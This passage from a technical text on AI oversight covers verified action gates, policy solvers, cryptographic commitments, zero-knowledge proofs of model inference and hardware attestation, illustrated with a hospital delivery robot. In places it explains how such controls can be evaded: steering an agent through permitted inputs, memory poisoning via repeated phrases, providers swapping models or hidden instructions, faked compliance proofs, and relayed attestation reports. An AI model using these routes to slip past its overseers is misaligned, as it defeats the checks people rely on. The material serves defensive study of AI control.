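It either finds one, which the reviewer can then examine, or proves that none exists.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example of a mistake that tests can easily miss. A rule allows network ports 80 and 443, but only in production. An agent simplifies the rule and leaves out a pair of brackets, so the production condition applies only to port 80, leaving port 443 open everywhere. A solver that compares the two versions finds the difference in seconds.

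Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because policy languages can express far less than programming languages. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison as one reason OpenShell is adopting Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, if Cedar's analysis confirms a property, the property holds for every possible request, and if it reports a violation, at least one request violates the property. Both guarantees depend on translating the policy correctly into the solver's language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) warns that subtle errors in the translation can silently break either guarantee, and provides tools for proving in Lean that an analysis is correct.

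*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AWS service, available in preview, that brings this kind of reasoning to companies that use AI agents. A language model drafts policies from a company's documents, and automated reasoning flags rules that conflict. Before approving a change, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company and early user, wants to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that government agencies, investors and banks give lenders.

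A solver can show which actions a policy permits, but those actions may still be unsafe. If the travel agent's policy allowed payments of up to 500 euros, five payments of 499 euros would all comply and would put the family 495 euros over budget. A policy can include a running total if the engine keeps a record of earlier actions, and *Tether* (2026) presents a verified engine that does this. The policy's author would still have to work out how fees, retries and cancellations affect the total and write rules for all of them. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, someone has to describe the same effects in the tool models, but the budget clause doesn't change and the agent does the rest of the reasoning. For routine requests, though, a policy is often better because people can read it and the agent doesn't have to prove anything.

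### Verifying the gate

A gate is also software, so it can have bugs. Moon and Varshney prove a gate correct using a method they call containment verification. They apply it to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI agents. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body in the verification language Dafny. Without a body, the procedure could return any action of the declared type, so the proof has to hold for every such action.

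The proof compares the framework with a simpler abstract machine that provably obeys the policy. Each step the framework can take must match a step of the abstract machine, and whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, the matching real step must too. By induction, the framework never breaks the policy, whatever actions the AI chooses. A refused action counts as an event with no effect, so the theorem limits what the framework does, not only what it writes in its log.

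The policy can refer only to data available to the framework, such as the type of action, its arguments and the current state. It can therefore limit payments but can't ban deception, because the format of a message doesn't show whether the message is true.

A specification can also pass verification while ruling nothing out. A framework that emptied the family's bank account would satisfy the policy "every payment the framework makes is one of the payments it makes", and Dafny would accept the proof. A less obvious example is "no payments while the account is frozen", if the account in the formal model can never freeze. The risk is greater when AI writes the specification as well as the proof, as it does in Moon and Varshney's work, because an empty specification is the easiest to prove. They filter out trivial specifications and also restrict the information available to the part of their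 system that derives the safety properties, so that it can't produce statements that are true by definition.

### Duties and dangerous refusals

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider published a limit on what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system and stop it. As Ciliberto and colleagues recount, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up after a finite stretch of behaviour. "Never strike a person" is a safety property, since a violation is visible at the moment of contact. "If a patient falls, eventually fetch help" isn't one. However long the robot has waited, it might still go for help, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

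Suppose a patient falls in a corridor at night and the robot is the only witness. A gate that blocks every movement keeps the robot from striking anyone, but the robot can also stand next to the patient until morning without breaking its rule.

A deadline makes the duty easier to check. "Send an alert within 60 seconds of recording a fall" is a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as the 60 seconds have passed. But a gate that can only block actions can't enforce it, because blocking neither sends the alert nor delays the deadline. The gate must be able to act, as the control routine does in Proof-Carrying Contracts. In the travel contract, it starts the refund before the 30 days run out, whether or not the agent cooperates.

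Suppose the robot's control routine runs every 5 seconds and needs up to 10 seconds to send an alert. If it starts sending at the first reading above 45 seconds, it starts by second 50 and finishes by second 60. Theorem 1 also requires this margin to be part of the rule. After 59 seconds without an alert, the robot has not yet broken the 60-second rule, but no routine can finish sending an alert in time. The engineers therefore have to strengthen the condition, as in the induction about the second speed limiter. They could require the routine to start sending by second 50.

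This guarantees that the alert goes out, provided the robot has recorded the fall and the network is working, but not that a nurse comes. Similarly, the corresponding theorem about contracts guarantees that settlement or termination begins by the deadline, but not that the bank completes the transfer. If the duty were to go and find a nurse in a busy ward, a small control routine would not be enough. The robot would need its learned model, and nobody has a proof about how that model behaves.

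A refusal can also cause harm directly. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the learned model sends a brake command whose attached proof contains an error. If the gate rejects the command and leaves the speed unchanged, the robot keeps driving towards whoever is in front of it. Ciliberto and colleagues deal with this by treating waiting as an action with its own tool model. The control routine may wait only if nothing that could happen during the wait would break the contract. Otherwise it has to correct the situation or close the contract. For the robot, this would mean braking without waiting for a valid proof.

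Sometimes neither acting nor refusing is safe. Suppose the robot carries medicines in a locked drawer that it may open only for staff of its own ward. During a cardiac arrest, a doctor from another ward needs the adrenaline inside. If the robot follows its rule and keeps the drawer shut, the patient may die. Closing the contract doesn't help, because the drawer still has to be open or shut. The hospital could add a second clause requiring that emergency drugs always be available to any doctor, but no control routine could satisfy both clauses in this situation. The Airlock requires evidence for the assumptions of Theorem 1 before it starts a contract, so it would reject this one, and the hospital would have to resolve the conflict between the clauses before the robot went into service.

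### Every action must pass through the gate

These guarantees assume that the AI system can act only through the gate, a condition security researchers have called complete mediation since the 1970s. Moon and Varshney explicitly make it a condition of their guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues show that without it, the tool models would have to include everything the agent might do on its own while a call was running. If that included breaking the contract, no call would have a valid proof, and the gate would refuse every call.

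When the assumption holds, the hospital can replace the learned model and keep all its proofs about the tools. Engineers mostly make it hold by how they build the system. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's supervisor, a program outside the agent's environment, keeps the real passwords and keys and supplies them only after a request has passed its checks. Greenlight also enforces its policies outside the software that runs the agent. The hospital robot's motors would have to accept commands only from the gate.

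Proofs about a gate usually don't extend to the layers underneath it. Moon and Varshney note that engineers audit the operating system and the sandbox around an agent but don't formally verify them. They recommend using such a sandbox with a verified gate, so that the sandbox limits the damage if something below the gate fails. Complete mediation restricts only the AI system. A porter who pushes the robot out of the way doesn't go through the gate, so the tool models have to allow for the robot being pushed.

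## What a cryptographic commitment fixes

A verified gate enforces whatever its rule file contains, so its proofs would not have stopped the technician from halving the stopping distance. A commitment lets people check later whether the file is still the one they agreed to, even if they trust neither the technician nor the robot's maker.

### Hiding and binding

To commit to a message m, such as the robot's rule file, the hospital picks a random number r and publishes

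c = Com(m; r),

where Com is a procedure that anyone can run. The hospital later opens the commitment by revealing m and r. Anyone can then recompute Com(m; r) and compare the result with c. Cryptographers define the security of such a scheme through two games that a cheater should not be able to win.

In the binding game, the cheater makes the commitment. They win by producing two different messages, m and m′, and numbers r and r′ such that

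Com(m; r) = Com(m′; r′).

A commitment scheme is binding if every feasible strategy has only a negligible chance of finding two different files that match the same published value. A hospital that could find two such files might show inspectors a strict rule file while its robots used a lax one.

In the hiding game, the cheater receives the commitment. They choose two messages, and an honest referee tosses a coin to pick one, commits to it with a fresh r, and gives the cheater c. The cheater then guesses which message the referee committed to. The scheme is hiding if no feasible strategy does noticeably better than the 50% success rate of blind guessing.

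Most safety rules ought to be public, so hiding often doesn't matter. It does matter if the file also contains the codes for the robot's medicine drawer. The random number r keeps the contents secret. Suppose the hospital left r out and the only secret in the file was a speed limit between 0.1 and 3.0 metres per second, in steps of 0.1. Anyone could then try all 30 possible files and see which one matched the commitment.

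No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If c reveals nothing about m, even to someone with unlimited computing power, then c must be compatible with every possible message, and that person could open it to any of them. For rule files, binding is usually the weak point, because the published value is much shorter than the file. Many files must therefore share each value, and the scheme relies on nobody being able to find two that do. A better algorithm could break the commitment, whereas no computer, however fast, can overturn a correct proof that the limiter respects v_max.

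### How hard it is to cheat

A common construction hashes the random number and the file together:

c = H(r ‖ m),

where ‖ joins two strings and r has a fixed length, say 256 bits. Anyone who can open c in two ways has found two different inputs with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision. The scheme is therefore binding as long as collisions are infeasible to find. Hiding requires the further assumption that the hash looks random to anyone who doesn't know r.

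A 256-bit hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. If it behaves like a random choice among them, any two different files collide, meaning they have the same hash, with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Hashing k files gives about k²/2 pairs, so a collision becomes likely once k reaches about 2¹²⁸. Matching a published hash is much harder and takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, because only one output will do. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would need about ten trillion years to compute 2¹²⁸ hashes, and 2¹²⁸ times as long to compute 2²⁵⁶.

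The figure that applies depends on who is cheating. An intruder who breaks into the hospital's network has to match the published hash. An employee of the robot's maker who drafts the rule file has an easier task, because they can prepare two files before the hash is published. They could write a strict file and a lax one, each with 130 places where an extra space makes no difference, and search for a variant of the strict file that has the same hash as a variant of the lax one. That would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The hospital can prevent this by choosing r itself, at random, after it receives the file.

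Such preparation has worked against an older hash function. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs, so by the calculation above this should take about 2⁸⁰ steps, but a flaw in the function let the researchers do it in about 2⁶³.

### Detecting a change and preventing it

If the technician changes 1.2 metres to 0.6 in a committed file, or only adds a space, the file no longer matches the published value. The mismatch doesn't show what changed, who changed it or whether the change mattered.

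A commitment makes alteration detectable but does not prevent it. A check the next morning would have helped explain the collision that the technician's change caused, but it would have been too late to prevent the collision. Prevention needs a mechanism that acts on a mismatch, such as a startup program that hashes the rule file and keeps the brakes on unless the hash is correct. That program then becomes part of the trusted base. If it runs only at startup, a file altered at noon will stay in use until the next restart.

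The published value also needs to be kept where the technician can't edit it. If it is on the same computer as the rule file, whoever alters the file can replace the value too. The hospital could print the value in the purchase contract or have a regulator post it online.

Some failures produce no mismatch. If someone deletes the file, there is nothing left to hash, and a 32-byte commitment cannot restore it. The file can also match its commitment while the gate ignores it or reads another copy, or while the laser scanner misses a patient. If the hospital tightens its rule after an accident and publishes a new commitment, the old file still matches the old commitment. Somebody has to establish which commitment is current, and that depends on who holds the keys that authorize changes.

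### Text, code, weights and history

The hospital has to decide what to commit to, because a commitment to the text of a rule fixes its characters but not how a machine interprets them. If a software update made the gate read "1.2" in feet, the unchanged file would require a distance of only 37 centimetres. When a rule is in ordinary language, the learned model interprets it, and the model's developers can retrain it without changing the text.

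Committing to the gate's code settles questions such as the units, but it also locks in any bugs. The limiter without a lower bound would still let the robot reverse at 5 metres per second, and its hash would still match the commitment. Nor does the commitment show which program is running. Somebody who holds the robot's signing key could run different code and sign the results as if they came from the committed program. Preventing this requires special hardware or a cryptographic proof that the committed program ran.

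The hospital can hash a learned model's weights, the numbers that training has set, as easily as a page of text. Changing any one of several billion numbers will change the hash. But nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do, so the hospital would be committing to behaviour it knows only from tests. Any further training also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't reveal whether someone has sabotaged the model or made it safer.

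For a history of actions, each new log entry eₜ goes into a hash together with the previous value:

cₜ = H(cₜ₋₁ ‖ eₜ).

Changing an old entry changes every later value, so a regulator who has written down only the latest value can detect an edit anywhere in the past. The chain doesn't restrict what the robot does next, and it preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the robot recorded nine metres of clear space just before it hit the patient on the floor, that false reading will stay in the log. The hospital could also leave an event out when writing the log, or keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to its insurer. To rule out a second log, it would have to publish each new value where both can see it.

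### An agent tied to its weights

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, combines commitments to code, weights and history in one working system. Its software agent reports to Solana, a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers maintain jointly and that can also run programs. The agent is a very small neural network with five inputs, 16 internal values that it carries from one step to the next, and five outputs. That makes

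16×5 + 16×16 + 5×16 = 416 weights.

A standard function expands the agent's secret key into 416 random-looking numbers, which Suzuki did not train. The same key always gives the same numbers.

At registration, the agent's host computer publishes the public key and a hash of the weights. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, to establish that both came from the same secret key. From then on, the program on the blockchain accepts a new step only if

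- a proof shows that the network computed the step from the previous internal state, using weights that match the registered hash
- that previous state is the latest one on record
- the agent's key has signed the new state.

The signature alone stops an outsider who lacks the key. The check on the weights stops the agent's own operator, who has the key, from swapping the network and continuing to sign as the same agent. When Suzuki tried such a swap, the program rejected it. In the main run, the agent took 166 steps over 2.36 days without a rejection, although the host software restarted twice. Even for a network this small, each proof takes about 39 seconds on a graphics card, which is too long for a robot that adjusts its speed several times a second.

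On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the right to upgrade the agent's programs on the blockchain, and anyone can check that this right is gone. The rule "accept only steps computed with these weights" is now about as hard to change as a rule in software can be. However, the programs run on a test network, and its operator may reset it, which would erase them. The host's operator can also switch the agent off. A thief who copied the secret key from the host would gain full control, and Suzuki could not move the agent to a new key.

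The guarantee covers which weights the agent used and whose key authorized each step, but not whether the outputs are harmless. Each output always lies between −4 and 4, but only because it is a sum of 16 terms smaller than 0.25 in size. If the outputs were speeds in metres per second, the agent could drive a robot at twice the delivery robot's speed without violating the guarantee.

In the basic version, the operator also chooses the inputs, so they can steer the agent without changing its weights. An extension accepts only inputs signed by a designated source, but signed inputs can still be false. Suzuki recalls that internet trolls "poisoned" the memory of an agent in another project, Spore.fun, by repeating a phrase until the agent echoed it. Suzuki's design would reject a direct overwrite of an agent's memory, but it can't stop anyone from influencing that memory through permitted inputs.

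Another extension lets the weights change. A function computes the new weights from the secret key, a counter and a value that the key holder supplies, and a proof shows that the new weights belong to the same agent. The key holder can privately try many values and keep the weights they like best, so they can steer the agent's behaviour while its cryptographic identity stays the same.

### When the cryptography weakens

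Commitments and signatures rely on certain calculations being infeasible, and in 2026 AI systems made some of those calculations much easier. HAWK was an experimental digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on it found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the attack halved HAWK's effective key strength.

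Key strength is an exponent, so halving it from 128 to 64 bits, for example, reduces the steps needed to break a scheme from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack could recover a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version of HAWK, in about three hours and 42 minutes on one server. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard at the time, but no production system was using it.

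RSA, a much older and widely used scheme, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large public number. Anyone who finds them can work out the secret key. On 19 September, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number in *RSA-896* (2026). The attack needed no new flaw in RSA. Eisele explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years.

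Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key, the size of the recent factoring record, offers 74 bits of security. Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash would take about 18 million billion times as many steps as breaking that key. Larger RSA keys are also far stronger. Kovacs (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents made 1,024-bit keys cheaper to attack in November, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure (*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

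Suppose the hospital's robots install any rule file that carries the safety officer's signature, and the signature scheme fails. An attacker could compute the officer's secret key from the public one and sign a file that allows a distance of 0.6 metres. The signature would look genuine, so the robots would install the file. The published hash of the original file doesn't depend on RSA or HAWK, so anyone who compared the new file with it would still see the mismatch. The proof about the speed limiter would also stand, since it involves no cryptography. Old signed records would become doubtful because the attacker could forge backdated ones, unless the hospital had published hashes of the real ones before the scheme failed.

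This is a reason to rely on hash functions where possible. The US National Security Agency (NSA) approves signature schemes built from hash functions for signing software, according to the list Stern (2026) presented in March. A hospital could sign its rule files the same way.

In December the concern spread to cryptography in everyday use. US agencies announced on the 2nd that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected schemes, but said these did not include the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers.

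The NSA told operators to check their systems for certain algorithms, including EdDSA signatures and pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many such schemes, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious but stresses that he is not a cryptographer. The NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so a scheme missing from its approved list isn't necessarily insecure.

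Suzuki's agent signs with an EdDSA scheme, and its zero-knowledge proofs rely on pairings. If Valsorda is right, an attacker who broke both could record steps that the agent never took. The hash of the weights would be intact but would no longer protect anything, because the attacker could copy it into a forged proof.

Developers would normally respond by releasing a new version with stronger cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written about a different set of AI-found results, recommends designing systems so that individual schemes can be replaced quickly. Nobody can replace the schemes in the programs that Suzuki froze in August. To keep this option for its robots, a hospital would have to let someone replace the software that checks signatures, and that person could also make the robots accept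 a different rule.

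## Showing that the committed rule is the one in force

When a regulator requests the rule file from a robot in another city, the robot can return one that matches the published hash while its gate reads a different copy. Querying the robot's software about which rule is in use doesn't solve this, because a tampered program can still return the right hash.

The same difficulty arises if the robot's learned model runs on a company's server. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that users can't check whether a response came from the model they were promised. A routing service might have swapped in a cheaper one, or an attacker might have altered the output on the way. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that a provider can skip layers of the network or replace the hidden instructions placed before each request, so a hospital that put its safety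 rules in those instructions could lose them without knowing.

The regulator can ask for a cryptographic proof that the committed program produced a given result, or for a signed statement from a chip about the software it has loaded.

### A rule as arithmetic

Cryptographic proofs of computation work with equations between numbers, so the rule has to be translated into arithmetic. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives a compact translation in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. An equation s = t becomes (s − t)², which is 0 exactly when s and t are equal. "And" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. A comparison such as "at most" has the value 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

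Take a rule with two clauses. The robot's speed v must be at most 200 centimetres per second, and the robot must either be standing still or be farther from the nearest person than its stopping distance. (Without "standing still", a visitor leaning on a parked robot would put it in breach.) Let R be 0 if v ≤ 200 and 1 otherwise. Let S be 0 if the nearest person is beyond the stopping distance and 1 otherwise. "Standing still" is the equation v = 0, which becomes v². The whole rule is then

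R + v²·S = 0.

At 200 centimetres per second the stopping distance is 120 centimetres. If the nearest person is 150 centimetres away, R and S are both 0, and so is the total. If the person is 100 centimetres away, S is 1 and the total is 40,000. When someone leans on a parked robot, S is 1 but v² is 0, so the total is again 0.

The translation works because no term is negative, so a sum is 0 only if every term is 0. A product is 0 if at least one factor is 0. A "for every" in the rule becomes a longer sum. If the robot records its speed and distance ten times a second, an hour's driving gives 36,000 of these totals, and the robot obeyed the rule in every record exactly when they add up to 0.

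R and S are not polynomials yet, so a practical system replaces them with further equations. To show that v is at most 200, the robot's computer can supply eight digits z₀ to z₇ such that

200 − v = z₀ + 2z₁ + 4z₂ + … + 128z₇, and zᵢ(1 − zᵢ) = 0 for each digit.

The second condition allows only the digits 0 and 1. At a speed of 250, the left side of the first equation is −50, which no choice of digits can produce.

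### A program as arithmetic

To do the same for a program, the computer records each step as a row in a table, and equations link the rows. The speed limiter's instruction v′ = min(v + a, v_max) becomes

(v + a − v′)(v_max − v′) = 0,

plus two checks that neither bracket is negative. The equation forces v′ to equal one of the two quantities, and the checks stop it from exceeding either. Another equation copies v′ into the next row as the new v.

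More equations tie the calculation to the commitment by requiring v_max to be the number in the file with the published hash. If the file contains a limit of 200 but the limiter used 300 to approve a speed of 250, no table containing that step satisfies all the equations.

The table also has to include the steps that lead to a result. Gabbay illustrates this with a program that computes powers by repeated multiplication. A table that contains 2² = 4 but lacks the step 2¹ = 2 fails the check, even though 4 is the right answer.

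### What the prover and the verifier do

The prover is whoever ran the program and has the full table. The verifier is whoever wants to be convinced, such as the regulator. Checking every equation would take the verifier about as long as running the program and would reveal everything in the table. With a succinct proof, the prover instead commits to the table, and the verifier tests it at a few random points.

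*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) builds on sumcheck, a method for testing whether a long sum has the value the prover claims. Suppose the robot recorded only four moments and was speeding in the last one, so that the four totals are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The polynomial g(x, y) = xy takes these values when x and y are each 0 or 1. A dishonest prover claims that the totals add up to 0.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts the claim. The prover sends the formula 0 instead.
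2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 5. The prover's formula now implies that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 0, although it is really 5.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The true formula, 5y, would expose the first lie, so the prover sends 0 again.
4. The verifier picks y = 7 and uses the commitment to find the real value of g(5, 7). It is 35, not 0, so the verifier rejects the proof.

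Other lies would almost certainly fail too. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula can match the true one for at most one value of the random number. Solberg's verifier chooses that number from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 36,000 terms needs 16 rounds.

For speed, Sable replaces each number with its remainder after division by the prime p = 2,130,706,433. An error of exactly p would then count as 0, so Solberg proves that the quantities in the equations always stay too small for this to happen. The system also multiplies each error by a random weight so that different errors can't cancel out.

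The prover and verifier don't need to be in contact. The prover can hash everything it has written so far and use the result as the next random number, which is hard to steer because the hash function's output is hard to predict. The proof is then a file that anyone can check, even years later. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover also masks the values in the file to keep data such as the weights secret.

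Gabbay proposes that AI agents attach a certificate of this kind to each important action. The certificate identifies the policy and the action, and the receiving system refuses the action if the proof fails. The certificate is a cryptographic counterpart to the logical proofs that the Airlock checks, and it can also keep the agent's data private. Gabbay has worked out the mathematics, but the cryptographic part is still being built.

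### The cost for a large network

Two systems published in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, can prove that a large language model produced a given output. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance, and Solberg gives the figures for Sable.

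| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion |
| Proving speed on one graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it without a graphics processor | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
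| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The two teams used different baselines for ordinary inference, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but both systems are much faster than earlier ones. The only earlier proof for the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, whereas FlashProve averages about nine seconds. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch on a model with 8 billion parameters. Sable needs about 0.02 seconds per token for a model four times as large, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents.

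The proofs differ in how much of a reply they cover. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks one token per proof and would accept a reply that someone had cut short. If the learned model wrote "proceed, but slow down at the doorway", a server could pass on only "proceed" with a valid proof. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop. If the model picks its words partly at random, the random numbers depend on a number the client supplies, so the server can't choose them freely.

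Sable's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the usual one. Graphics processors normally round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Solberg replaces the network with a whole-number version that gives exactly the same result every time. Its most likely next token matches the original's in 86.3% of positions on a standard text collection. A hospital would have to test and steer with the whole-number version, because a proof about it does not apply to the original.

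Song avoids the problem by letting the original model run as usual and afterwards proving a random selection of its calculations, with a tolerance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

Random checks deter a provider from saving money by running a smaller model, because almost every calculation would then be bad. By default, though, the system tolerates bad work up to just under half the total cost. One altered command among thousands could make the robot hit somebody, and random checks would probably miss it.

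Proofs of complete computations will probably come to require less computing power, but they may still require a lot. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for the steps at which a network's neurons switch on or off, and proved a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor. Adding processors doesn't always speed up the proofs. *zkComposer* (2026) found that zkGPT, an earlier system, stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads on a 192-core machine.

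Suppose the robot's learned model takes a tenth of a second to produce a command. A proof would take 41 to 50 times as long, or four to five seconds on the same hardware, and the robot would travel eight to ten metres in that time. The hospital therefore can't wait for a proof before each movement, so the proofs could reveal a violation only after it had happened. Proving every command from a ten-hour day would take the same hardware more than 400 hours, so the hospital would need up to 50 such processors to finish in a ten-hour night. Alternatively, the regulator could pick about 2% of the commands at random for a single processor to prove overnight.

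### Asking the hardware

Attestation is much faster because the chip only identifies the software it loaded and doesn't show that any calculation was correct. That identification depends on how the robot starts up.

When someone switches the robot on, its processor runs a small program that the manufacturer has stored permanently in the chip. With secure boot, this program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the gate. If a signature is wrong, the robot doesn't start. But secure boot accepts anything the manufacturer has signed, including an old version of the gate with a known bug, unless the chip also rejects old versions.

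Measurement creates a record of the loaded software that outsiders can examine. Before each program starts, the previous one hashes it and adds the result to a register in the chip:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(program)).

Software can extend this register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. The operating system adds the gate's hash to the register before the gate runs, so a tampered gate can't remove the evidence. The gate also has to add the rule file's hash when it reads the file. Otherwise, the technician could put in the 0.6-metre rule without changing the measurement.

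The regulator can then check the robot from a distance:

1. The regulator sends the robot a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs this number and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The robot returns the signed report with a certificate in which the chip's maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The regulator checks both signatures and compares the register's value with the one that the approved software should give.

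The random number stops the robot from reusing a report made before the tampering. If the software is open, the regulator can also build it and calculate the expected value without relying on the manufacturer.

Many server chips can also seal off a protected part of memory, called an enclave, so that not even the server's operator can read or change what runs there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using attestation so that encrypted data can be read only on servers verified as trustworthy. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the family and the travel agency use attestation before signing to check which version of the Airlock is running. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that anyone can then host the Airlock, because the parties check the software and don't have to trust the host.

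A measurement describes the software at the moment it was loaded. If an attacker later uses a bug to change the running gate, the register keeps its old value and the chip signs a report that shows no change. Attestation is therefore more useful when the gate is formally verified, because the proof can rule out many such bugs and the attestation shows that the verified version was loaded.

### Trust, cost and evidence

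With attestation, the regulator has to trust the chip's maker. Song says this means trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke several enclaves, and the chip makers replied that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks. Physical access is harder to restrict for a hospital robot than for a server in a locked data centre, because the robot works in corridors and is regularly opened for repairs. The technician whose changes the regulator wants to detect might have the easiest access.

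With a cryptographic proof, the regulator doesn't have to trust the robot, the hospital or the chip, but must still trust the cryptography, the program that checks the proof and the source of the commitment. Solberg insists that the server must never supply the commitment, because it could then choose what it has to prove. FlashProve's developers proved the security of their protocol in Lean, but according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The developers do provide a slow checker tied to the Lean proof, which agreed with the fast checker on every test.

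Recent advances in code-breaking threaten attestation more than they threaten FlashProve and Sable. Both build their commitments from hash functions, so breaking elliptic curves would not let anyone forge their proofs. But many attestation reports carry elliptic-curve signatures, and if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, an attacker could forge some of those reports without physical access to a chip.

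Attestation takes far less computing than the cryptographic proofs, because the chip only has to sign a short report on request. The proofs take 41 to 94 times as much computing as running the model. However, attestation requires suitable chips, and Song notes that the confidential-computing systems for graphics processors do not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

The two also provide different evidence. A cryptographic proof shows that certain inputs, put through the committed program, give a certain output. Song notes that the proof is about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". Suppose the hospital drives its robots by a lax rule all day to save time, then feeds the day's sensor readings to the committed program and proves what that program would have commanded. The proofs are valid, but the motors received different commands. Song argues that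 this trick is pointless for a provider trying to save computing power, since the provider still has to do the honest calculation. That argument doesn't cover the hospital, which used the lax rule to make deliveries faster.

To catch this, the regulator needs a trustworthy record of what the motors did. Attestation helps because it concerns a particular chip. The gate can create a signing key when it starts and include the public half in its attestation report. If the motor controller accepts only commands signed with that key, a different program can't drive the wheels. The controller then becomes part of the trusted base. A hospital could reasonably use attestation for live control and save cryptographic proofs for disputes in which nobody trusts the hardware.

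### Signed readings that are false

Both approaches take the inputs as given. For the patient lying below the scanner's beam, the recorded distance of nine metres makes S equal to 0, so the committed program correctly allows full speed. A proof of that calculation would be valid, and an attestation report would show the approved software.

The laser scanner could sign each reading with its own key, so that nobody could alter the measured distance on its way to the gate. The signature would show where the reading came from, but the scanner would still miss the patient. A dirty lens or a mirror on the wall would also produce false readings with valid signatures.

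In the extension of Suzuki's agent that uses signed inputs, each input must also carry the expected step number, so the operator can't reuse an old reading, such as one of an empty corridor. If the robot's scanner numbered its readings this way, a missing number would also show that somebody had dropped a reading.

A second sensor that works differently can expose some false readings. Suppose the robot's measuring wheel slips on the floor and reports 2.0 metres per second while the robot drives towards a wall at 2.5. After four seconds, the wheel has recorded 8 metres, but the laser scanner shows that the wall is 10 metres closer. The gate can brake when the two disagree. Comparing the sensors provides useful evidence but not proof, because both can fail at once and the gate may be unable to determine which is right.

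Information from other computers raises the same problem. The hospital's building system might report that a corridor is closed to patients, and the robot might then use a higher speed limit there. If a nurse has reopened the corridor and nobody has updated the record, the report is false even though the building system signed it. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

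### Other machines and other rules

Proof and attestation cover only the machines that someone checks. A hospital could run ten robots with the committed rule and an eleventh without it, and the reports from the ten would not reveal the eleventh. A tampered robot might also forward the regulator's random number to a hidden robot running the committed rule and return that robot's report as its own. Tying the report to a key inside the gate, and the key to a serial number on the chassis, makes this harder. Finding the eleventh robot still requires purchase records or a physical search of the building.

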